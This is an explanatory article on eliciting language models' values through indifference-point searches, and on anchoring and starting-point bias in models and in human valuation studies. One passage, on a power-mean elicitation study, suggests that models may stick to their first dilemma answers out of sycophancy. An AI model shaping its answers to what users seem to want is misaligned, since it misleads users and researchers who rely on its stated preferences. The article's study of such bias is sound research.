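# Order and Anchoring Effects When Language Models Are Asked What They Value

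## How a language model's values are measured by searching for an indifference point

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of human writing and then on human feedback, until it answers questions, follows instructions and makes small decisions for its users. Value elicitation means asking such a model questions, or giving it choices, to infer what it values and how much. The result often depends on how the questioner arranges the questions, though ideally it would not. The model can favour whichever option comes first, change its answer after an earlier question, or move its answer towards a number that happened to be in the prompt (the text it receives). Psychologists have studied such order and anchoring effects in people for half a century, and researchers now also look for them in language models.

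Expressing a model's values as figures is useful to both users and auditors. A model that books travel or keeps a diary has to trade its user's money against the user's time and comfort, with no correct answer to look up. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) had six models decide whether a user should wait an extra hour for an appointment in return for a refund. The refund at which the models began to agree to the wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and anyone delegating such decisions would want to know where their model falls in that range. Auditors can use the figures to check the results of training. If developers mean a model to put a human injury above any ordinary repair bill, a measured exchange rate between the two shows whether training achieved that, and gives some basis for predicting what the model will do in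 untested cases. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which claims that language models have coherent value systems, reports exchange rates of this kind.

All these methods measure stated preferences, which are the preferences a model's answers express, whether or not anything stable lies behind them. Economists distinguish these from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do. The two can differ. People may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job, as Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) note in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. The distinction is less clear for models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts a model's decisions in written moral dilemmas as revealed preferences, but nobody is actually hurt or paid as a result of those decisions, so "stated" is the safer word for anything inferred from a model's answers alone.

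### The indifference point

Researchers might want to know how much property damage a model would accept to prevent one injury. Almost any model will accept one dollar of damage, but it may well refuse to accept ten billion dollars. The indifference point is the amount in between at which the model is equally willing to choose either side of the trade-off.

"Equally ready" means that the model is as likely to give one answer as the other, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model picks each word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered models a choice between a sum now, from $0 to $1,000, and $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years. They asked each question 100 times and took the sum that the model chose half the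 time as the switching point. Cedro and colleagues used the same 50% criterion. They offered 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the yes and no answers, and took the amount at which the curve crosses one half.

A curve fitted to a model's choices will cross one half somewhere even if the model has no indifference point. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) put a fixed schedule of offers to twelve models in a bargaining game. Three never acquired a threshold, and one of these accepted every offer in all 540 games, taking 10 points where a refusal would have guaranteed 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at the point the payoffs implied. Even a model with a clear threshold can choose inconsistently around it. Cedro and colleagues found that some models refused rewards of exactly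 €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting both smaller and larger amounts. For a similar reason, *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) averages a model's choices over the whole range of amounts, on a logarithmic scale, instead of looking for a single crossing.

### Four ways to find it

The quickest way to find an indifference point is to ask the model for it directly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. In one type of prompt, they described a user and asked for the most that user would pay for an item. In another, they showed two items with their prices and asked what change in the second price would make the user indifferent between them. The second type of answer should be derivable from the first by subtraction. If a user would pay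 at most $200 for one room and $150 for another, and both have the same price, the second must become $50 cheaper for the user to be indifferent. Across six models, the two types of answer persistently disagreed by large amounts. Repeated calls reduced the scatter in each answer but not the disagreement between them.

Researchers can instead offer amounts and let the model say yes or no. In bisection, the researcher picks a range wide enough to contain the indifference point, offers its midpoint, and discards the half that the answer rules out. In an invented example, the range runs from $0 to $640,000 of damage, and each prompt asks the model to choose between one injury and the stated amount of damage.

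| Step | Damage offered | Invented answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320,000 | Refuses the damage | $0 to $320,000 |
| 2 | $160,000 | Accepts | $160,000 to $320,000 |
| 3 | $240,000 | Refuses | $160,000 to $240,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | Accepts | $200,000 to $240,000 |
| 5 | $220,000 | Refuses | $200,000 to $220,000 |
| 6 | $210,000 | Accepts | $210,000 to $220,000 |

The estimate is the midpoint of the remaining range, $215,000. Six questions have narrowed the range from $640,000 to $10,000, whereas going through a list of amounts $10,000 apart would have taken 63. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) gives the usual stopping rule, which is to stop once the interval is shorter than a tolerance chosen in advance. Its version of the search uses four comparisons per round, between neighbouring quarter points of the interval, while the simple version uses one.

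A staircase moves in fixed steps instead. The researcher might begin at $100,000, raise the damage by $20,000 after every acceptance and lower it by $20,000 after every refusal. A model with the preferences in the table would accept six offers in a row, then alternate between refusing $220,000 and accepting $200,000. The estimate is the average of the amounts at which the direction changed, which is $210,000. Bisection and staircases are both iterative searches, meaning that each answer determines the next amount offered, and both need a starting value, the first amount offered. In a bisection, the researcher may not notice that they have chosen a starting value, because it follows from the range.

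The fourth method, the multiple price list, fixes all the amounts beforehand. Economists have used it on people since the 1980s. In the version that *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) describes, a person chooses on each line between the same lottery and a different sure payment, and the experimenter then pays out on one line drawn at random. The sure payment at which the person is indifferent is their certainty equivalent for the lottery. Models are given the list without the payment. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) put eight choices into a single prompt, each between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell by a cent a line, from 20 cents to 13. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises the concern that the order and range of a list shown in full may sway the people who read it, for instance towards always taking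 the bets later in the list.

Researchers can avoid showing the model a list by putting each amount in a separate prompt, in random order if needed. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, with 49 offers between $1 and $25 for an hour's wait, varying only the country where the user lives. This design does not depend on a starting value, but researchers still have to choose the grid of amounts. When He and colleagues tried other grids, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's price for a user in Switzerland stayed between $8.50 and $10.00. Mistral-Large-3's price for a user in Afghanistan was $12.30 with 20 evenly spaced amounts, $20.80 with 49 and $15.00 with 100, and it rose above $25 with 49 logarithmically spaced amounts. Earlier offers cannot have caused these differences, because each prompt contained only one offer. The model's answers were probably too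 inconsistent for any curve to give a precise price.

### One conversation or many

A model keeps no memory between calls, so earlier offers can influence later answers only if they are part of the conversation the model is given. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. (A newer feature, still in beta, can store the conversation on Anthropic's side instead.) The earlier turns need not be genuine, so a researcher can test the influence of earlier answers by inserting one that the model never gave.

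A researcher can run all six bisection steps in one conversation or run each step in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains none of the earlier questions or answers. In a single conversation, the prompt at step six includes the $320,000 from step one and every answer since. An earlier offer can affect a later answer only through text still in the prompt or through the rule that picks the next offer. A fresh context removes the first route but not the second, because the five previous answers still determine the sixth offer of $210,000. If the results of a search in fresh contexts still depend on the starting value, the cause is how the search rule and the model's answers combine, not text from earlier steps.

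When the questions come from a fixed list and each is asked in a fresh context, earlier questions can't affect later answers by either route. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked every question in an independent call and also shuffled the order, which in that setting guards only against changes in the service while the experiment runs. Independent calls also make models harder to compare with people. Abdel Haq and colleagues had people choose between six pairs of life stories in a row, while GPT-5.4 saw each pair in isolation, so only the people could be influenced by earlier pairs.

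### Noise, wording and forced choice

Sampling noise is the chance variation between answers to the same prompt. It hardly matters far from the indifference point, where the model gives the same answer nearly every time. Near that point, the two answers are about equally likely, and most of the questions in an iterative search fall there. Cedro and colleagues repeated every question five times and resampled the answers 2,000 times to measure how much the fitted price varied. Llama 3.3's price for an hour's wait, €0.96, barely varied, while GPT-4o's price for a painful electric shock was €149, give or take €30.

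Repeating a question reduces only sampling noise. Cedro and colleagues found that the same Llama model would wait an hour for €0.96 when asked in English but turned down every offer up to €1,000 when asked in Chinese. Writing the request in the first person, as if the user were typing it, cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49. In a study by He and colleagues, a paraphrase moved Mistral-Large-3's answers from continent averages between $9 and $18 to $25, the top of the scale, for all 193 countries. This happened even with the temperature set to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's answers. Any effect of a starting value has to be detected against shifts of this size.

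Most of these studies also use forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options and cannot decline. This avoids neutral answers, which a bisection can't use because they rule out neither half of the range. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which offered a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one, every model chose "Balanced" every time. The drawback of forced choice is that it records a preference even when the model has none. *Mind the Gap* instead lets the model answer "Equal" or "Depends", leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports their frequency separately.

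### Anchors, starting points and order

An anchor is a number that pulls an answer towards itself when shown beforehand. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The prompt mentions either 10 or 65 before a question about African countries in the United Nations. If the answers are higher after 65 than after 10, the number has acted as an anchor.

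Starting-point bias occurs when a search's final result depends on its starting value. For example, a search for the price of an injury might end at $215,000 after a first offer of $320,000, but at $60,000 after a first offer of $20,000. An anchor in the conversation can cause this bias, and so can the search rule.

An option-order effect is a change of choice when the same options appear in a different order. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between pairs of hotel rooms and had to drop several small models from the analysis because they kept choosing the first room whatever it offered. A bisection would give a meaningless result for such a model, with no sign of an error. The search in the table would climb to $635,000 with "accept the damage" as the first option and sink to $5,000 with the options swapped.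 *Incoherent Values?* (2026) guards against this by showing every comparison in both orders.

A question-order effect is a change in an answer caused by earlier questions in the same conversation. For example, a model might put a lower price on a broken arm if it has just put a price on a death than if the broken arm comes first. Asking each question in a fresh context prevents this effect because the model sees no earlier questions.

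For anchors there is a standard measure of strength, the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995. It is the share of the distance between two anchors that reappears between the answers given after them:

anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The answers are medians over many people or many runs. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean of 0.49 in people, according to *Fooling with facts* (2019). *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured 0.00 for gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions, but 0.90 to 1.01 for the same model on questions about invented quantities. Comparing studies requires some care because *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025)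 takes the absolute value of the fraction, so answers that moved away from the anchors would score the same as answers that moved towards them.

Amounts of money often span several orders of magnitude, and there the linear form misleads. Jhang uses a logarithmic one:

log anchoring index = (ln high answer − ln low answer) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

Suppose a prompt includes either $1,000 or $100,000 before the question of how much damage is worth accepting to prevent an injury, and the median answers are $4,000 and $20,000 respectively (these figures are also invented). The linear index divides the $16,000 gap between the answers by the $99,000 gap between the anchors, which gives 0.16. The logarithmic index compares ratios. The answers differ by a factor of 5 and the anchors by a factor of 100, so the index is ln 5 / ln 100, or 0.35. The linear index makes the anchor's effect look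 weak, but ratios are a better guide for a quantity that could plausibly be anywhere from hundreds of dollars to millions.

### A search for a model's idea of justice

Iterative searches on language models are much rarer than single questions with anchors in them. One real example comes from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, wanted to know how a model weighs harm to some groups against harm to others. They assume that it scores each outcome by a power mean,

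M = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

where each s is the harm to one group, each w is that group's known weight, and a lower score is better. The unknown is p. At p = 1 the score is the weighted average harm, which is how a utilitarian would judge. As p grows the worst-off group counts for more, and at p = ∞ nothing else counts, which is a strongly egalitarian view.

Each query asks the model to choose between two outcomes, and the choice narrows the range of possible values for p. In an invented example with two equally weighted groups, outcome X harms one group by 10 and leaves the other unharmed, while outcome Y harms both by 6. At p = 1, the harm scores are 5 for X and 6 for Y, so X is better. At p = ∞, they are 10 and 6, so Y is better. The two outcomes score equally at p ≈ 1.36. A model that picks X therefore has a p below 1.36, and one that picks Y has a p above it. The next dilemma can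 narrow the remaining range further.

The search uses bisection. Becquey and colleagues measure the distance between two values of p by the largest difference between the scores the two values give to any one outcome, and they bisect using an upper bound on that distance which adds up along the range. Halving the range of p itself would waste queries, because going from p = 1 to p = 2 changes many verdicts while going from 1,000 to 1,001 changes practically none. With their method, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to the tolerance, so halving the tolerance adds about one query. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the search took at most 10 queries on average and never more than 25.

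Becquey and colleagues ran the search on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout at temperature 0, in 100 experiments with varying group weights, starting at either p = 1 or p = ∞. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models came out roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1 and tended to come out more egalitarian when it started at p = ∞. A model whose choices all followed one fixed p would have ended in about the same place both times. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the first dilemmas make a model stick to its initial position, perhaps out of sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), and they propose mixing in random dilemmas to counter this. This explanation holds only if the earlier dilemmas were in the prompt when the model answered the later ones. The researchers do not state in their three-page abstract whether successive dilemmas were posed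 in the same conversation. If each had a fresh context, the starting value could have affected the result only through the search rule.

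## Anchoring and starting-point bias in people

Becquey and colleagues found that language models' answers depend on a starting value, and researchers have long studied the same dependence in people. Economists encountered it in the 1970s, when they began asking the public what clean air or unspoilt scenery was worth. Psychologists were already studying a similar tendency in people's guesses about facts.

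### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. Each subject said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for subjects who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, which gives an anchoring index of 0.36.

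In a second demonstration, the experimenters supplied no anchor and gave subjects five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw it in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably people multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and adjusted upwards from that partial product by far too little.

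Both of these questions have correct answers, but the question of how much someone would accept for an hour of their time does not. Researchers can therefore detect anchoring in valuations only by giving people different anchors and comparing the results. Eric Johnson and David Schkade did this in 1989 with certainty equivalents for lotteries, the guaranteed amounts that people value as much as the lotteries themselves. Asking people whether their certainty equivalent was above or below some figure moved the amount they then stated towards that figure.

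### Bidding games

Contingent valuation is a survey method for pricing things that nobody sells, such as a clean river, by asking people what they would pay for them. In the 1970s and early 1980s, interviewers usually did this with a bidding game. The interviewer names an amount. If the respondent would pay it, the interviewer raises the bid until the respondent refuses. Otherwise, the interviewer lowers it until the respondent accepts. The final bid counts as the respondent's value. This is an iterative search like the staircase, except that it stops at the first change of direction.

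Robert Rowe, Ralph d'Arge and David Brookshire reported in 1980 that each extra dollar in the starting bid added 60 cents to the final bid. Critics replied that the survey had not defined atmospheric visibility, the good being valued, precisely enough. Boyle, Bishop and Welsh designed a cleaner test in *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games* (1984). They drew starting bids at random from a wide range and fitted a straight line relating final bids to starting bids. The slope of this line is zero if the starting bid has no effect.

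For 188 boaters and canoeists valuing the scenery along the Wisconsin River, with starting bids from $10 to $120, the slope of final bids on starting bids was 0.315. It was 0.405 in data from another team's survey of sport divers in Louisiana. For 69 hunters bidding on an imaginary permit for a one-day deer hunt, it was 0.152, so a hunter who first heard $400 would finish about $46 above one who first heard $100. For 68 other hunters bidding in the same way on permits they could really buy, the slope was −0.026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error (0.023) was small enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the imaginary market. Boyle and colleagues concluded that starting-point bias might exist only when no money changes hands.

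*Starting Point Bias in Bidding Games* (1985) describes two explanations for starting-point bias, both proposed earlier by Rowe and his co-authors. Under the exasperation effect, a respondent whose true value is far from the first bid gets tired of the questions and stops early. Under the information effect, the respondent takes the first bid as a hint about what a reasonable answer would be. Boyle and colleagues thought the information effect was more likely, because they had used large steps to keep the bidding short and, in their experience, bored respondents announced the most they would pay.

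Survey designers tried several ways around the problem:

- Some asked an open question and let respondents write down any amount.
- Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson handed people a payment card, which listed what households with similar incomes paid for other public services, and asked for a single figure.
- Others made each respondent one take-it-or-leave-it offer and fitted a curve to the yes and no answers across the sample.
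- A fourth group kept the bidding but let respondents choose the first bid.

All of these had problems. A payment card also shows people numbers, which may act as anchors. Bateman (1995) called the uncertainty that open questions induce "a major concern". In the deer-hunt study, bidding from a self-chosen start raised hypothetical bids more than real ones, which suggests that the bidding led people to state amounts they would not actually have paid. Take-it-or-leave-it surveys often added a second offer, higher after a yes and lower after a no, to get more information from each respondent. This made them two-step searches. Veronesi, Alberini and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, were still examining how much the first offer distorts the results.

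Averages can hide starting-point bias. Boyle and colleagues found no significant difference between mean values from their bidding games and those from other methods, even though individual bids clearly depended on the starting bid. If random starting bids raise some people's answers and lower others', the mean may barely change.

### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that starting-point bias persists when people make real purchases. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided whether one of these answers would lead to an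 actual sale, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

Students with above-median digits offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, students in the top fifth of digits offered $55.64 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an arbitrary anchor sets the level of people's valuations, which are then consistent with one another.

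Students may have little idea how much they will enjoy a keyboard, so the next experiments used something people could sample in full beforehand, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. In the first, 132 participants listened to it for 30 seconds. Some were then asked whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, some were asked about 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times each. Each time, a computer drew a random price, and if it was higher than the participant's price, the participant heard the noise and received the computer's price. Under this rule, participants do best by stating their true minimum.

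Participants asked for an average of 59.6 cents to hear the noise after the 50-cent question and 39.8 cents after the 10-cent one. Those without an anchor asked for 43.9 cents, so most of the difference came from the high anchor. The gap did not close over nine rounds of hearing the noise and being paid for it. Within each group, however, participants asked for more money for longer noises, and the ratios between the prices for different durations were about the same whatever the anchor.

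In a later experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against each other in an auction, and everyone in a group had the same anchor. Bids within each group converged towards a price that depended on the anchor. In another experiment, people made valuations without using money, by choosing between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise for various lengths of time. The table gives the anchoring index for each experiment, calculated from means instead of medians.

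| What people valued | Anchors | Mean after low anchor | Mean after high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, priced individually | 10¢ and 50¢ | 39.8¢ | 59.6¢ | 0.49 |
| Noise, priced by auction | 10¢ and $1 | 43¢ | $1.30 | 0.97 |
| Noise, first of three sounds | 10¢ and 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 72.8¢ | 0.49 |
| Longest noise preferred to the drink | 1 and 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds | 0.67 |

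The order of the questions also mattered. In a version with sounds ten times as long, participants who started with the shortest sound wanted $3.78 for 100 seconds and ended up wanting $7.15 for 600 seconds. Those who started with the longest wanted $5.16 for 600 seconds and ended up wanting $2.01 for 100 seconds. The two groups' opening prices were fairly close, although one sound was six times as long as the other. From there, the first group raised its price as the sounds got longer, and the second lowered its price as they got shorter.

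Ariely and colleagues conclude from this that orderly valuations are necessary but not sufficient evidence of stable preferences. Economists usually infer preferences from how choices respond to changes, such as whether people buy less when the price rises. But a person can pass every such test by remembering earlier choices and staying consistent with them. Someone who has agreed, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for an average bottle of wine will price a rare bottle higher, and both answers will seem to reflect a settled taste. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even consumers who choose at random among the bundles they can afford will, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises.

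Consistency of this kind also depends on people seeing the cases side by side. In a survey that Ariely and colleagues cite, people said they would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. Valuations vary much more with quantity when the same person prices both amounts.

### Limits of the effect

The anchors changed the prices people put on the noise but not how they ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling ice cream. In another experiment, 72% of participants whose first anchor was 10 cents preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, compared with 64% of those whose first anchor was 90 cents. That difference is not significant, though with 44 participants only a large one would have been. Apparently, people can have a firm view of how bad something is relative to other things without having a firm view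 of its dollar value.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the anchoring procedure and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. The hunters who could actually buy a permit are another exception. They may know what a permit is worth to them, whereas nobody knows the price of a noise. But business students presumably know something about wine and chocolate too, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The large figures in the table are best read as examples of how much anchoring can change a valuation rather than as typical effects.

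### Midvalue splitting

In all of these experiments except the bidding games, the anchor came before the valuation and was not part of it. But decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices by putting numbers on their preferences, often have to suggest a starting value as part of their method. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested one such method at Delft University of Technology with 320 participants.

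Midvalue splitting measures how much a person values each level of an attribute, such as an apartment's rent. If rents run from €700 to €1,500, the midvalue is the rent at which a drop from €1,500 to the midvalue is worth as much to the person as a drop from the midvalue to €700. The analyst proposes a figure, asks which drop is worth more, and keeps proposing new figures until the person values both drops equally. The analyst then splits each half the same way and draws a curve through the points to show how value changes with rent.

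Sun and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group considered low rent proposals of €860 and then €1,020, and another considered high proposals of €1,340 and then €1,180. Two groups received counter-anchors, one seeing €860 and then €1,340 and the other seeing them in reverse. The last group received no proposals. Everyone then stated their own midvalue. The second proposal did not depend on the participant's answer to the first, so the experiment measures the effect of two early proposals, not the outcome of a full iterative search. Participants also did the exercise for commuting distance. The results are average midvalues as a fraction of the range, where 0 is the lowest rent or shortest commute.

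| Group | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Low anchors | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| No anchor | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High anchors | 0.49 | 0.45 |

For rent, the high anchors raised the midvalue by 0.07 of the range, or €56, compared with the low ones. This is a medium-sized effect by the usual statistical standards. The anchoring index depends on which proposal counts as the anchor. It is 0.12 for the first proposals, which were 0.6 of the range apart, and 0.35 for the second, which were 0.2 apart. For commuting distance, the low and high groups differed significantly when compared directly, but a test across all five groups narrowly missed significance.

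Both remedies gave less extreme rents than the high anchors did, and Sun and colleagues judge them about equally effective, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. As with the noise, people without an anchor answered much like those with a low one, so mainly the high anchor needed correcting. For commuting distance, the counter-anchored groups did not fall between the two extremes. In a further test, participants first adjusted an apartment until they liked it as much as two others, so it should have scored 0.5 on their own value curves. It averaged 0.52 after low anchors, 0.59 after high ones and 0.54 to 0.56 with the remedies. The low anchors came closest to the benchmark, so a remedy that produces answers between the low-anchor and high-anchor ones does not necessarily remove the bias.

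Midvalue splitting includes a consistency check, in which the person judges whether the two middle segments of the finished curve are equally valuable. Sun and colleagues note that this check can't detect anchoring, because an anchor can shift all the points together and leave the curve consistent. They also describe a 1997 study by John Buchanan and James Corner of two computer-aided methods for production scheduling. The starting solution affected the outcome in the method that prescribed one, but had no significant effect in the method that let users explore freely.

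*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports a follow-up with 336 participants from the same recruitment and questionnaire, so it is not an independent replication. Participants weighed rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops by stating, for example, what cut in rent would be worth as much as the shortest possible commute. The middle attribute received an average weight of 0.272 when they made all comparisons against their most important attribute, 0.331 when they made them against their least important, and 0.299 when both sets were combined. The researchers attribute the gap to people starting each adjustment at an attribute's worst level and adjusting too little. However, anchoring is an inference from the direction of the shift, because no analyst supplied a starting number and the experiment did not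 vary the worst level.

### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. If that is right, anything that makes people work harder should reduce the effect. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found in 2005 that paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from anchors they had generated themselves, as in the multiplication problem. But incentives and warnings have generally had less effect when someone else supplied the number, which suggests that those anchors work in some other way.

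Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack explained anchoring as selective retrieval. To decide whether a keyboard is worth $80, a person thinks of reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still in mind when the person names a price. If so, thinking of reasons against the anchor should weaken its effect. Mussweiler and his colleagues confirmed this in 2000, and the counter-anchors used at Delft are based on the same idea.

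Boyle and colleagues favoured a less psychological account, in which people treat the anchor as information. This fits bidding games well, since a respondent could reasonably assume that an interviewer's opening bid reflects what scenery costs. It is harder to reconcile with anchoring on social security numbers, which obviously carry no information about value. It also implies that the order of several anchors is irrelevant, because the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

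Ariely and colleagues tested that implication with three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each sound, the 44 participants considered a hypothetical offer. Half saw offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half saw them in reverse order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63.1 cents, compared with 45.3 cents for those who had started at 10, even though their most recent offer was 10 cents and the other group's was 90.

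This result favours the idea that people construct the preference on the spot. They have no price for the noise until somebody asks, so almost anything can influence the first answer, and later answers follow from it. The yes-or-no replies in the same experiment also fit this idea. At the first sound, 55% accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference that could be chance. At the third, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90. People became sensitive to the amount only after they had priced a few sounds. This is a problem for iterative searches such as bisection, which discards half of the range based on the first reply.

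Construction better explains when an anchor will matter than how it works. It is compatible with either adjustment or retrieval, and Ariely and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Construction may also explain why the order of the counter-anchors hardly mattered at Delft, where the averages for rent were 0.45 and 0.46. Those participants saw both numbers before stating any value, so they had no earlier answer to be consistent with. In the noise experiment, people named a price after every offer, and the first price they named may have influenced their later prices more than the first number they saw.

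## How a starting value can change the result of a search

Anchoring experiments measure how a number affects the person or model that reads it. In an iterative search, the starting value also determines which amounts come next, so it can change the result even when it doesn't affect anyone's judgement. The result can depend on the starting value in at least five ways, and one invented example can illustrate them all.

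Suppose a travel-booking model will spend up to $100 of a user's money to spare them a night in an airport when nothing in the procedure distorts its answers. This $100 is its unbiased indifference point. One researcher starts the search for this point at $10, and another starts at $10,000. The figures that follow are calculated from this hypothetical example, not measured in a real model.

### A lasting pull from the first offer

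If the search takes place in one conversation, the first offer is still in the prompt at the last step and may keep drawing the model's threshold towards itself. The simplest way to write this down is as a weighted average on a logarithmic scale:

log(threshold) = (1 − w) × log(unbiased value) + w × log(starting value)

The weight w is 0 if the starting value has no effect and 1 if the model adopts it entirely. With w = 0.3 and logarithms to base 10, a start at $10 gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, or a threshold of about $50. A start at $10,000 gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, or about $398. A search with enough range and enough questions will locate these thresholds precisely, but neither is the $100 the model would have settled on without an anchor.

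The two results differ by a factor of 7.9, which is the ratio of the starts (1,000) raised to the power 0.3. The unbiased value makes no difference to this ratio. If we write the equation once for each start and subtract, the unbiased value cancels:

log(high result) − log(low result) = w × (log(high start) − log(low start))

So w is the logarithmic anchoring index. A researcher can measure w from two searches and then solve for the unbiased value. In this example, the solution is (1.7 − 0.3 × 1) / 0.7 = 2, the logarithm of $100. This correction works only if nothing other than the starting value made the results differ.

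Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed the same weighted average for survey respondents, but using dollar amounts rather than their logarithms. With a weight of 0.3, their version would put our two thresholds at $73 and $3,070. The second is hard to believe for someone who would otherwise pay $100, so the logarithmic version is more plausible when the starting values are this far apart.

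Averaging over several starts doesn't reliably remove the pull. In simulations, Herriges and Shogren recovered the correct mean valuation but underestimated how much valuations varied. Veronesi and colleagues point out that the mean was correct because the valuations were symmetrically distributed and the first bids averaged about the same as the true mean. In our example, starts of $10 and $1,000 are equally far from $100 on the logarithmic scale. They lead to results of about $50 and $200, whose geometric mean (the average on that scale) is $100. Starts of $10 and $10,000 lead to results whose geometric mean is $141. A researcher who does not yet know the indifference point can't space the starts evenly around it.

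Earlier offers can also affect answers without acting as anchors. Veronesi and colleagues review a suggestion by Richard Carson and his co-authors that respondents may treat a second price as a move in a negotiation, or suspect that a cheaper offer is for a scaled-down version of the good. A model offered a lower price after every refusal could likewise treat the offers as a negotiation and keep refusing to get a better one. Bargaining would presumably lower the result whether the search starts at $10 or $10,000, whereas an anchor would lower it in the first case and raise it in the second.

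### A pull towards the current offer

The current offer in each question could also act as an anchor. We can estimate its effect by putting it into the equation in place of the starting value. At an offer of $1,000, the threshold rises from $100 to about $200, which is below the offer, so the model still refuses. At an offer of $10, the threshold falls to $50 and the model still accepts. At an offer of $110, the threshold rises only to $103, so the model still refuses.

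This is true of every offer. The model accepts when its threshold is above the offer, which means when

(1 − w) × log(unbiased value) + w × log(offer) > log(offer)

If w is below 1, subtracting w × log(offer) from both sides and dividing by (1 − w) leaves log(unbiased value) > log(offer), which does not depend on w. The pull moves the threshold only part of the way towards the offer, so it cannot change the yes-or-no answer.

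Herriges and Shogren assumed that the first bid affects only the follow-up answer. Lechner, Rozan and Laisney (2003), in *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up*, assumed that respondents revise their valuation before they answer the first question. The same algebra shows that, in a search without noise, the lasting pull leads to the same result under both assumptions, because the anchor and the current offer are the same number at the first question.

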